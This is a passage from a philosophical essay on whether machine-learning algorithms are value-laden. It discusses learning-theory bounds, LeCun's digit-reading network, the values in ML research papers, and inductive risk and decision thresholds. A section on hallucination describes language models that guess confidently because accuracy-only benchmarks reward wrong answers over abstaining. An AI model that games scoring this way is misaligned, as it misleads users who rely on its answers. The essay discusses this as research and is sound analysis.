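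- If it happens to none, the pick can look up to *ε*/2 better than it is, and the best candidate up to *ε*/2 worse. The pick did at least as well on the examples, so its true error rate is at most *ε* higher.

Suppose an engineer wants to be 95 per cent sure of coming within five percentage points of the best candidate, so that *ε* and *δ* are both 0.05. She needs about 8,500 examples for 1,000 candidate rules and about 14,000 for a million. A list a thousand times as long requires only about 65 per cent more data. Narrowing the margin to 2.5 points would require four times as much data.

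A list of candidate rules can still be too long. A spam filter with thirty yes/no features distinguishes more than a billion kinds of message. If the engineer considers only the 62 rules that use at most one feature, about 6,300 examples are enough. If she instead counts every possible way of labelling the kinds as a candidate, the formula gives about 600 billion examples, hundreds of times the number of kinds. She might need fewer, since the formula gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one. But the weaker no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner that has seen fewer than half of the kinds will do badly for some way of labelling them.

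So the engineer has to restrict the candidates whether or not she likes simple theories, which is why Sterkenburg calls simplicity a condition of the guarantee and not an independent virtue. The rules themselves need not be simple. A thousand bizarre rules chosen at random before she looked at the data would come with the same guarantee as a thousand elegant ones. For infinite sets of candidates, theorists measure capacity instead of counting the rules. The best-known measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of cases that the candidates can label in every possible way.

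The theorem doesn't specify which thousand rules to consider, so she still needs beliefs about spam. The number of rules she can safely consider also depends on how much data she has, and this may depend on her employer's budget.

The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the cases the filter will later classify. Spammers break this assumption when they change their wording to get past a filter. Sterkenburg thinks theorists adopt it partly because it makes the mathematics easier. They can do without it in some settings, as in the method of weighting forecasters that Schurz defends. So adopting it isn't a purely epistemic choice, though that doesn't make it a moral one.

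### Digits from the Buffalo post office

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a neural network that reads single digits from American postcodes. In a neural network, layers of simple units pass numbers to each other. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on the result. The researchers trained the network on 2,549 printed digits and 7,291 handwritten ones from mail that went through Buffalo, New York. They shrank each digit to a 16-by-16-pixel image.

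If every unit were connected to every unit in the layer before, the network would have "far too many parameters to be able to generalize correctly", Le Cun and colleagues wrote. They used what they knew about shapes to restrict it:

- Each unit in the first layer receives only a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, because it helps to recognise a shape by first detecting small local features and then combining them.
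- Groups of 576 units share the same 26 weights, so that they detect the same feature in different places. A feature that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful elsewhere, since parts of a character shift a little when someone writes it differently.
- Further layers average the results of neighbouring units. For more complex features, the exact position matters less.

The first layer has four such groups, and so 104 weights, where without sharing it would have 59,904. The whole network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 weights that training can set independently. It misread 3.4 per cent of 2,707 new digits, and all the digits it misread were handwritten. Le Cun and colleagues traced about half the mistakes to an earlier step that cuts the postcode into separate digits, and another quarter to wrong labels.

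This is a good example of what Sterkenburg means by an epistemic motivation. The researchers based these restrictions on facts about images and chose them to make the network more accurate. They also knew the theory and explained in a companion paper from the same year that having fewer free weights lowers the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension and so makes correct generalisation more likely.

However, the theory gave the researchers only general guidance. If a computer stores each of the 2,578 weights as a 32-bit number, the network can represent up to 2^82,496 different rules. By the formula for finite sets, about 46 million examples would then be enough, but the researchers had 9,840. Without shared weights, it would take about 1.7 billion. The theory therefore supports sharing weights, but the evidence that this particular network worked came from testing it on new digits.

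Other choices had less to do with images. Le Cun and colleagues trained the network to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the correct ones, as a substitute for the obvious target, the number of misread digits. They used gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in whichever direction reduces the error. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the number of misread digits unchanged, so gradient descent can't use that number to choose a direction.

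The substitute loss can favour a network that makes more mistakes. Suppose that the correct output is always 1 and that any output above zero counts as a correct reading. One network gives 0.1 for each of ten images. It makes no mistakes, and its average squared error is 0.81. Another gives 1 for nine of the images and −0.5 for the tenth. It misreads one digit, but its average squared error is only 0.225, so it does much better on the substitute loss.

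Sterkenburg lists further choices of this kind from the companion paper, such as the random starting weights and the curve that turns each unit's total into its output. The philosopher Wendy Parker calls such choices "epistemically unforced", because the evidence and the theory leave several options open. Computing power was also limited, so one round of training and testing took about three days. It is also doubtful that the examples are independent, because one person usually writes all the digits in a postcode.

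### Is convenience a value?

If practical aims count as non-epistemic values, as they have throughout, then the choice of the substitute loss is value-laden. But Johnson has ethical and social values in mind, and it's less clear that choosing a convenient formula involves any of those. Sterkenburg cites Henschen (2021), who holds that conventional and pragmatic reasons are different from value-laden ones, and Brown (2024), who answers that pragmatic considerations are "no less problematic than other nonepistemic values". Sterkenburg leaves the question open.

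Henschen's view is plausible when the options are equally good for everyone they affect. Picking the easiest is then much like tossing a coin, which doesn't trouble people who worry about political interference in science. But a choice that is convenient for the engineer can harm other people. Suppose a network that needs less computing more often misreads a 7 with a bar through it, so people who write their sevens that way get their letters late. Brown's answer fits this case better, because an engineer who knows this and still picks that network to save a day of computing has put her time ahead of their post.

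Sterkenburg's position has shifted. In the abstract of a December 2024 draft, Sterkenburg wrote that a general argument from underdetermination does not warrant the conclusion that learning algorithms must be value-laden. In the revision, published in *AI and Ethics* in April 2026, Sterkenburg keeps the objections to Johnson but grants that engineers inevitably make non-epistemic judgements when they turn epistemic reasons into a working program.

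This concession supports Johnson's conclusion, but Sterkenburg arrives at it by examining what engineers do, not by arguing that epistemic values are really social values. The concession may therefore not apply to the superhuman engineer in Johnson's question. With unlimited computing power, that engineer could search for the network that misreads the fewest digits, without the substitute loss. She would still have to decide whether all misreadings are equally bad. Sterkenburg had set that decision aside as part of the problem, but admits that the problem's boundary is unclear in this example, because the engineers chose their loss function partly to suit their training method.

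### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Le Cun and colleagues had more training examples than free weights, but many modern networks have far more weights than examples and can fit their training data perfectly in countless ways. Classical theory gives no useful guarantee for such a rich set of candidates, yet these networks often do well on new cases. Sterkenburg, citing a 2021 review by Mikhail Belkin, writes that theorists do not yet understand why. Engineers now have to choose between restricting the candidates, as the classical theory advises, and aiming for "benign interpolation", in which a network fits every training example exactly and still generalises.

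The training method seems to be part of the explanation. Suppose a spam filter adds a weight *w*₁ to a message's score if the message mentions a prize, and a weight *w*₂ if the sender is unknown. The only training example has both features, and its correct score is 2. Any two weights that add to 2 fit it exactly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, because both features are present. If they start at 0 and 0, they end at 1 and 1. If they start at 1 and 0, they end at 1.5 and 0.5. A new message that mentions a prize but comes from a known sender then scores 1 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. If the filter deletes everything that scores above 1.2, it deletes this message only in the second case.

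The candidates and the data were the same both times, so the starting weights determined how the filter classified the new message. An engineer who picked them for convenience has made an inductive assumption, perhaps without noticing. Sterkenburg accepts that in present-day deep learning the inductive bias seems to come partly from the general training method, which makes it less clear where the general rule ends and assumptions about the subject begin. It is also harder to claim an epistemic motivation for an assumption nobody can state. The engineer may still have evidence that the whole system works, if she has tested it on the right cases.

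Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* that people can build and train a model for a science without drawing on that science's theories, though they need the theories to use the model. If so, engineers can carry their methods from one science to another with little change. This conflicts with Sterkenburg's account less than it seems to. The network for reading postcodes relied on facts about images in general, not on a theory of handwriting, and a similar design might work for X-rays. An engineer who reuses the design relies on its record elsewhere and on the assumption that the new images resemble the old ones in the relevant ways.

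That assumption can be difficult to check. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti 2026) compares two ways of preparing brain scans for a program. Psychiatrists can help engineers choose features that matter in psychiatry, such as the thickness of the cortex, and can explain the choice by the standards of their field. When a network constructs its own features, it is hard to tell whether they meet those standards.

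### What researchers praise in their own work

The postcode reader is only one case. For a broader picture of the reasons that researchers give, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. One member of the team was Ravit Dotan. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper sentence by sentence and noted every quality that the text presents as desirable. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and found 59 such values. The most common were:

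| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no social need, and only 4 rigorously explained how the work would meet one. Two mentioned that the research might do harm, and none mentioned justice or autonomy.

Deciding what a sentence praises takes judgement. Two team members each annotated 40 per cent of the papers, and they agreed on about 87 per cent of individual decisions. After allowing for chance, their agreement on which values a paper contained was only moderate, at 0.45 where 1 is perfect. They agreed more closely on which values were most common overall.

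Birhane and colleagues argue that the values in the table are socially loaded, even though most of them look epistemic and so might seem compatible with the value-free ideal. The papers measure performance by averaging over all cases with equal weight, which can work against groups with few cases in the data. A preference for very large data sets helps organisations that can afford to collect them. Birhane and colleagues found that efficiency usually meant being able to build something larger with the same resources. Of the papers that praised efficiency, only 15 per cent valued needing few resources, and none gave evidence that efficiency would help people with little computing power. In the same period, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 to 55 per cent.

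Much of this concerns who benefits from the research. A researcher may want accuracy for its own sake even if large companies gain most from it, so a benefit to the powerful doesn't show that anyone chose a method in order to benefit them. The efficiency figure is more direct evidence about reasons. If researchers recommend their work partly because it saves time, memory, data or money in 84 per cent of influential papers, practical aims are among the reasons they openly give. This fits Sterkenburg's concession well. Still, these researchers were writing to persuade reviewers, so their stated reasons may differ from the ones they acted on.

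A later survey covers far more papers in less depth. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, used them to build word-based classifiers, and ran these on 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer vision researchers emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty, much as in the earlier study, while researchers on operating systems and computer architecture emphasised efficiency and performance. Mentions of seven of the ten values became more common in the AI fields over the decade, though researchers may only have learned to advertise their work more explicitly. Birhane and colleagues had also tried automatic labelling, and found that it picked up obvious values but missed subtler ones.

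### Accuracy against interpretability

Engineers may also want a model to be interpretable, and many philosophers think this requires giving up some accuracy. A doctor can follow a short list of rules but not the workings of a network with millions of weights, though the network may make fewer mistakes. On this view, only a value judgement can settle how much accuracy to give up. Grote and Buchholz argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that evidence and theory can sometimes settle it.

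They set two conditions for a real trade-off. It must be impossible to have both qualities in full, and the choice must be hard, meaning each option is better in some respect and neither is clearly better overall. Engineers can avoid the trade-off if either condition fails.

The first condition can fail when the data consist of a few meaningful features. Grote and Buchholz cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who predicted rearrest with three rules that use only a person's age and number of past crimes. Rudin reports that the rules are as accurate as the commercial COMPAS tool. For images, where individual pixels mean little, engineers can build knowledge of the subject into a network. One such network for mammograms compares parts of a new image with typical examples it has learned, and shows doctors which areas it used. It is nearly as accurate as the best opaque networks.

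Grote and Buchholz argue that the second condition fails for AlphaFold. Researchers use its predictions of protein shapes as hypotheses to test in the laboratory. Nobody is close to understanding how proteins fold, so for now researchers should simply choose the most accurate model.

This last argument assumes that prediction is the goal. Someone who cared more about understanding proteins might prefer a less accurate model that gave some insight into folding. The value-free ideal lets scientists choose their goals for non-epistemic reasons, so its defenders can accept this example, but values still influence the earlier choice of goal. Grote and Buchholz do not claim that machine learning is value-neutral, and they grant that some trade-offs may have no epistemic solution. They also point out that nobody has proved that accuracy and interpretability conflict in general, partly because "interpretability"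 has no agreed definition.

Medicine is a harder case than protein research because "close to the best" can still mean extra missed tumours. An interpretable model might make up for this if doctors could catch its mistakes, but the experiments so far are discouraging. In one that Grote and Buchholz describe, people could follow a simple model's predictions better than those of an opaque one, but they made no better decisions and failed to correct its errors. The participants in such studies are usually not experts, so doctors might do better. If doctors missed fewer tumours with the interpretable model than with the opaque one, a hospital would have an epistemic reason to choose it. If they missed slightly more but could explain each diagnosis to the patient, the hospital would have to weigh the explanations against the extra missed tumours.

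## Does the risk of error force a moral judgement?

A hospital that wants explanations as well as correct diagnoses has to decide how much each matters. According to the error argument, the hospital would face a moral question even if it cared only about correct diagnoses, because a program can miss a tumour or raise a false alarm, and the two mistakes harm patients in different ways. The argument applies even to an engineer who has built a learning algorithm entirely on evidence and theory, because it doesn't rely on doubts about simplicity or consistency.

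### Accepting a hypothesis, and accepting the data

The first premise of Rudner's 1953 version of the error argument is that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, so Rudner concluded that scientists can't do science without making ethical judgements. He meant more than the judgements they make as citizens or when they decide whether to join a weapons project. Critics have mostly attacked the first premise, beginning with Richard Jeffrey, who proposed in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide whether to accept hypotheses.

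In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to decisions that scientists make long before they accept a hypothesis, such as which method to use and how to classify the data. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan 2022) gives an example that fits this point. Researchers studying whether American police stop drivers because of their race needed to know each driver's race, but the records contained only the officer's impression. They thought some of these impressions might be wrong, and suggested asking the drivers or having someone else judge from their licence photographs. The choice of labelling method might affect whether the police looked biased. If the study wrongly cleared the police, lawmakers might leave a real injustice uncorrected. Whoever chose how to label the drivers took part of that risk before anyone had tested a hypothesis.

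### Where to set the threshold

We can state precisely the claim that the required evidence depends on the harm of a mistake. Suppose a program gives a patient a probability *p* of having cancer, and the hospital must either order a biopsy or send the patient home. Let c(FP) be the harm of a false positive (an unnecessary biopsy) and c(FN) the harm of a false negative (a missed cancer). Assume correct decisions do no harm.

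- If the hospital orders the biopsy, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c(FP).
- If it sends the patient home, the expected cost is *p* × c(FN).
- The biopsy therefore has the lower expected cost when *p* is greater than c(FP) / (c(FP) + c(FN)).

This fraction is the decision threshold. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is 0.1. A patient with a probability of 0.3 goes home in the first case and has a biopsy in the second, although the evidence about the patient is the same. The formula assumes that the program is calibrated, meaning that of the patients it scores at 0.3, about 30 per cent have cancer.

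The formula also works in reverse. Anyone who uses a threshold *T* acts as if a false alarm were *T*/(1 − *T*) times as bad as a miss. In the small spam filter, one kind of message was spam 60 per cent of the time. A provider that deletes such messages acts as if losing a wanted message were at most one and a half times as bad as letting spam through. If it believes that losing a wanted message is ten times as bad, its threshold should be 10/11, or about 91 per cent, and it should deliver all of these messages.

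A provider may choose a 60 per cent threshold without thinking about harm. Then no value motivated the choice, but a user who has lost a job offer can still ask what justifies it, and the filter's 60 per cent confidence is only part of the answer. The rest need not be a moral principle, since a company may care only about how many customers it will lose with each mistake. This is still a non-epistemic reason, and the decision to count the company's losses and not the user's has moral consequences.

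### Costs inside the training

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that engineers often weigh the consequences of errors while constructing the model, before anyone decides how to use the probabilities it produces. In cost-sensitive training, the loss function gives different weights to false alarms and misses. The engineer writes these weights in a table called a cost matrix, and the learning algorithm looks for the model with the lowest weighted total of errors. Cost-insensitive training gives both mistakes the same weight.

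Karaca's main example is a bank that sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks. To put invented numbers to it, suppose that the bank has records of 300 borrowers, 100 each with low, medium and high savings. Of these, 40, 20 and 5 respectively failed to repay. The learning algorithm may choose among four rules:

| Rule | Bad loans made | Good customers refused | Total cost if both count 1 | Total if a bad loan counts 3 | Total if a bad loan counts 5 |
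|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 65 | 0 | **65** | 195 | 325 |
| Refuse low savings | 25 | 60 | 85 | **135** | 185 |
| Refuse low and medium savings | 5 | 140 | 145 | 155 | **165** |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 235 | 235 | 235 | 235 |

The same data and learning algorithm produce three different models, depending on how the bank weighs a bad loan against a lost customer. Karaca says this weighing reflects a trade-off between financial risk-taking and financial security, and that the training data cannot settle it. A bank that considers a bad loan as bad as three lost customers will lend to an applicant with medium savings, while one that considers it as bad as five will refuse.

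This claim is stronger than Rudner's because the value judgement now affects what the learning algorithm returns as well as whether anyone accepts it. But the claim depends partly on the kind of model. Karaca's loan model outputs only "accept" or "refuse", so the bank has to supply the costs before training. If the model had output default rates of 40, 20 and 5 per cent for the three groups, the bank could have applied its costs afterwards and reached the same three policies.

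Karaca also thinks that part of the evaluation is purely epistemic. Whether a model's answers match the correct labels in a set of test cases is a matter of fact, and engineers should check it without regard to what they would like to find. They need values to judge whether the match is good enough for the intended use. Karaca reads Douglas as allowing values a wider role than this.

### Is it neutral to count all errors alike?

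An engineer might hope to avoid the question by giving every mistake the same weight. But even Karaca, who thinks that equal weights serve only to maximise accuracy, warns that accuracy can mislead when one of the two classes is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and that a hospital is comparing three programs:

| Program | Tumours missed | False alarms | Share of patients classified correctly | F1 score | Total cost if a miss counts 1 | Total cost if a miss counts 9 |
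|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears everyone | 10 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Flags only obvious cases | 5 | 0 | 99.5% | 0.67 | 5 | 45 |
| Flags doubtful cases too | 0 | 10 | 99.0% | 0.67 | 10 | 10 |

A program that finds every tumour can have the same accuracy, measured as the share of correct answers, as one that finds none. A hospital that considers one missed tumour as bad as nine false alarms would choose the program that flags doubtful cases, even though it ties for the lowest accuracy of the programs compared.

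For rare classes, Karaca recommends the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases that a program finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Karaca treats the choice of this measure as purely epistemic. That seems doubtful, because the two programs with a score of 0.67 differ in the way that matters to patients, with one of them missing half the tumours. For a given number of tumours found, a miss and a false alarm lower F1 equally, so someone who adopts it has again taken a position on how the two errors compare.

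The best argument for equal weights is that they favour nobody, but whether they avoid a moral judgement depends on how the output is used. An astronomer who sorts a million galaxies into two types for a catalogue may want as many correct entries as possible, and have no reason to mind one mistake more than the other. The reason for using equal weights is then epistemic. But when a hospital acts on the output, using equal weights means treating a missed tumour as no worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Few doctors would defend that, and any who did would have to appeal to the effects on patients rather than to truth. Equal weights can be the right choice, but the engineer can't justify them for a cancer screen by saying that they leave values out.

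### Why language models guess

Chatbots can avoid some mistakes by replying "I don't know", but they often give an answer anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Induction explains part of this. A model can learn spelling from a large body of text because spelling follows patterns, but it can't infer one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove that even if the text contained no errors, the first stage of training would tend to produce models that get such facts wrong. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect a model at this stage to give false answers about at least a fifth of birthdays.

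Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage that. Developers compare models on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never lowers a score and sometimes raises it, as in many school exams. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine used this marking. The tenth used a scale on which "I don't know" might score lower than an answer containing false statements.

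They propose telling the model in the question itself that a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is right with probability *p* then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) for answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of 1 makes it worthwhile to answer above 50 per cent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 above 90 per cent. The formula is the same as the hospital's, with a wrong answer as the false alarm and the point lost by withholding a right answer as the miss. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, which treats a wrong answer as never more harmful than silence.

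The choice of penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking of models. In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 factual questions to two OpenAI models. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined most of the questions. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, but GPT-5-mini ranks higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a twelfth of a point.

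Someone has to choose *t*. The 2025 paper grants that the ideal penalty might reflect the harm that errors do, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. For example, the 2026 paper says that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the number of people a lift can carry. The authors think the thresholds in a test can be "somewhat arbitrary or even random", since the aim is to see whether a model adapts to whatever penalty it is given. That is reasonable for a test, but people who ask a chatbot about a lift rarely state a threshold, so its developers have to set, deliberately or not, how high its confidence must be before it answers.

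### Tests that penalise wrong answers

Some tests now penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a set of factual questions that penalizes incorrect guesses but not declining to answer. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index reported that tests for false answers were struggling to gain wide use, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes AA-Omniscience.

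The current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, subtracts a model's percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of right ones, which implies a threshold of 50 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67, getting 79 per cent right and therefore about 12 per cent wrong. If each wrong answer subtracted nine points instead of one, the same answers would score about −29, which is worse than declining every question. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, on one of its settings, gives a wrong answer to only 4 per cent of the questions it doesn't get right. With the nine-point penalty, it would score above −29 even if it got only one question in five right. A model instructed about the harsher penalty might answer fewer questions, so these calculations don't predict how either would do on such a test. They do show that "most reliable model" has no definite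 meaning until someone says how bad a wrong answer is.

Stating the penalty helps only if models respond to it. Kalai and colleagues tested this in early 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. The models declined more questions as the stated penalty rose, but still so few that, with penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

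Small models may hardly respond to the threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models. With the threshold at 75 per cent, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20 to 91 per cent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the share by less than one percentage point. The models declined more often mostly because of the wording, so the increase doesn't show that they had become careful.

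Moon then applied the threshold from outside the model, by estimating how likely each answer was to be correct and discarding those below the cut-off. At thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 per cent, the models' answers to 46, 17 and 4 per cent of questions now passed. This worked less well when the estimates came from a different set of questions, and in one such test the result was worse than never answering. So a developer can decide sensibly how much errors matter and still fail to build a system that acts on that decision. If a user states a threshold and the model doesn't follow it, the system's balance of errors comes from its training instead, and perhaps nobody chose it.

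### Are experts responsible for their mistakes?

All these cases involve a decision to do something: operate, lend, delete or answer. Douglas needs more than this, because the value-free ideal already lets people use values when they apply results. Her answer is that experts are responsible for their errors in the same way as everyone else. A driver who looks at a phone and hits a cyclist can't reply that driving is a technical matter. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, sets out a version of her argument that Brown and Stegenga published in 2023, building on work by Joyce Havstad. In shortened form, it runs:

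1. If scientists need not consider the foreseeable consequences of error, they are not responsible for what they do as scientists.
2. If they are not responsible for what they do as scientists, they do not have the same moral responsibilities as the rest of us.
3. But they do have the same moral responsibilities as the rest of us.
4. So scientists ought to consider the foreseeable consequences of error.
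5. Where this means weighing consequences that are not epistemic, non-epistemic values have a legitimate role inside science.
6. In the cases that Douglas discusses, some of the consequences are clearly not epistemic.
7. So in those cases, non-epistemic values have a legitimate role inside science.

This version is valid, meaning that anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. But the conclusion covers only cases where someone can foresee harm. It may not apply to the galaxy catalogue, and it doesn't establish that all inductive inference needs values. This limit matters little for Johnson's question, which is only about algorithms that affect people.

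Someone might also reject the third premise because some jobs come with special permissions. A defence lawyer may argue for a client whom a private citizen would have a duty to report, and perhaps a scientist may likewise leave the consequences to others. Brown replies that a role can add or change duties but doesn't plausibly cancel all the ordinary ones; a lawyer, for example, still may not bribe a witness.

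Brown expects most critics to attack the fifth premise instead. Perhaps scientists can take the consequences of error seriously and still judge the evidence by epistemic standards alone. Havstad, drawing on Douglas, answers that a scientist who deliberately ignores harm, or tosses a coin, also has a non-epistemic reason for doing so. But that reason might support a general policy without playing a part in any particular inference. Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht (2023), in *Value-Free Ideal Is an Epistemic Ideal*, describe such a view, which Liam Kofi Bright found in the writings of the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois. Du Bois wanted scientists to seek only the truth, because otherwise the public would stop trusting them and elected politicians could not use their results.

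A scientist who only has to form an opinion can follow a policy of this kind. It is harder to see how the policy could work for a program whose output triggers an action. Suppose a hospital decides to ignore harm and orders a biopsy only when the probability of cancer exceeds 95 per cent, because that figure seems scientific. By the threshold formula, the hospital is acting as if an unnecessary biopsy were nineteen times as bad as a missed tumour.

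### Believing and acting

Isaac Levi replied to Rudner that accepting a hypothesis as true differs from acting on it. A mushroom collector may be convinced that a mushroom is edible and still not serve it to her guests, because a mistake could kill them. That risk is a reason to cook something else, but it doesn't change the evidence about the mushroom. If scientists, as scientists, only decide what to believe, they could follow the same canons of inference whatever the practical stakes.

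Levi's distinction suggests a different reading of another example from Sullivan, who compares two neural networks of similar design. One distinguishes skin cancer from harmless moles. The other classifies people as gay or heterosexual from photographs of their faces, and its makers offered it as support for a biological theory of sexual orientation. Sullivan argues that scientists should demand more evidence before accepting the second, because people have used theories about faces and character to justify racism and eugenics. But Sullivan also says doctors already have good evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, whereas the link between faces and orientation is scientifically controversial. A follower of Levi could say that this difference in evidence is enough to explain why the second claim needs more support, and that the history of eugenics is a reason for care in publishing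 or using it.

Both reasons probably matter, and the example doesn't separate them. Separating them would require two hypotheses with equally good evidence, only one of which would be dangerous if false. In that case I find Levi's view plausible for private belief, since it would be odd to become less convinced of something merely because being wrong would be terrible.

Brown replies that private belief is not what matters in science, because scientists publish their findings and other people rely on them. Publishing is an action, so scientists have to consider what will happen if they are wrong. Kevin Elliott similarly says that scientists often accept a claim in the sense of using it as a premise for further reasoning or action, whether or not they believe it.

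Levi's distinction is even less help with a deployed program. When a filter deletes a message, it holds no belief that could be judged by a different standard from the deletion. Its engineers can believe, on purely epistemic grounds, that it loses one wanted message in a thousand, but whether that rate is good enough is a separate question. If accepting a trained model means approving it for use, as in Johnson's examples, then accepting it is an action, and Levi would allow practical consequences to count in that decision.

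Henschen, who revives Levi's distinction, adds that scientists need not accept a hypothesis outright. They can accept it hypothetically, by giving its probability and calculating the harms and benefits of relying on it. An engineer might tell the bank that the rule refusing applicants with low savings is best *if* a bad loan is three times as bad as a lost customer. This is honest and useful, and the bank then decides how bad a bad loan is compared with a lost customer. Brown objects that the engineer still has to decide how many qualifications to include. A report that covers every possibility is safe but may not help anyone decide, and how much safety to give up for usefulness is partly a practical question.

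Henschen also answers Douglas's point about earlier decisions. If a scientist might have mislabelled some data, he says, that uncertainty becomes part of the total uncertainty about the hypothesis, so it needs no separate judgement. Brown replies that this confuses uncertainty with risk. Uncertainties can be added up, but risk includes the harm an error may do, and an early mistake may do a different kind of harm from a late one. In the police records, for example, labelling errors make the finding about bias less certain, and a statistician could include that in the final estimate. But a study that puts the officer's impression above a driver's own account may also wrong the driver, even if its conclusion about the police is correct.

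### Can moral reasons refute an epistemic ideal?

Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht think that Douglas's argument cannot refute the value-free ideal, even if it is right about what scientists should do. They understand an ideal as advice for reaching a goal, so to refute it a critic has to reject the goal or show that the advice doesn't lead there. Pointing out that a just society might not have the strongest economy, for example, doesn't refute the ideal of a just society. The goal of the value-free ideal, they say, is objectivity, which is an epistemic goal. Douglas objects that scientists who follow the ideal may cause harm, because they cannot reduce both kinds of error at once and must choose which to risk. But that choice is due to limits of time and money, and the harm is a moral matter, so her argument shows only that an epistemic ideal can conflict with a moral one. Sheykh Rezaee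 and Bikaraan-Behesht do not claim that the epistemic ideal should take priority.

Brown instead judges the value-free ideal by whether scientists should follow it, all things considered, because it is supposed to guide their work. If moral duties regularly override the ideal in research that affects people, it is not a good guide to that research, even if it correctly describes what pure objectivity would require. An engineer building a cancer screen gains little from being told that the ideal still holds but that she should not follow it in this case.

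The claim about practical limits is also only partly true. With more data, a program can often reduce both misses and false alarms, as when a larger study helps it distinguish tumours from harmless lumps more accurately. But more data would not help the small spam filter with the messages that are spam 60 per cent of the time. Even Johnson's superhuman engineer, given only the filter's three features, would have to choose between deleting wanted messages and delivering spam.

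However, this doesn't quite prove Douglas right. The engineer has learned everything she can from the features, perhaps without considering any moral or practical aim, and now only has to decide what to do with the messages. A defender of the value-free ideal can say that her inference ended with the 60 per cent, and that deleting the message is a use of the result, which the ideal has always allowed values to influence.

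## Could an algorithm report only probabilities and leave the values to its users?

A spam filter could report that a message is 60 per cent likely to be spam, without deleting it, and let users set their own rules. Someone waiting for a job offer might check every message rated below 95 per cent, while someone who gets a lot of junk might set the threshold at 50. The provider would no longer have to judge how bad it is to lose a message. Philosophers of science discussed a similar division of labour in the 1950s, with a scientist rather than a filter reporting the probabilities.

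### One probability for the doctor and the vet

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed with Rudner that nobody can accept a hypothesis without judging how bad a mistake would be. He concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses, because people who rely on the same hypothesis may have different things to lose.

His main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Inspectors find no live virus in a sample, so the whole batch is probably safe. Whether that is probable enough depends on who will get the vaccine, which the hypothesis that the batch is safe doesn't specify. If the probability is 99.9 per cent, a vet might vaccinate pet monkeys, while a doctor might refuse to vaccinate children. Whether a scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, her decision will be wrong for one of them. Adopting the strictest standard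 that anyone needs would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. But if she reports the probability, both can decide correctly.

Jeffrey thought the problem was worse for scientific laws, because people rely on a law for many purposes and the consequences of a mistake differ for each one. Many learning programs are also used for many purposes. The makers of a weather program, for example, don't know whether a user is planning a picnic or a rocket launch.

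He also listed "great difficulties" with his proposal. It needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and even with one it would be hard to apply. It also doesn't resemble science as we know it. Electrodynamics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

### Is reporting a probability also a decision?

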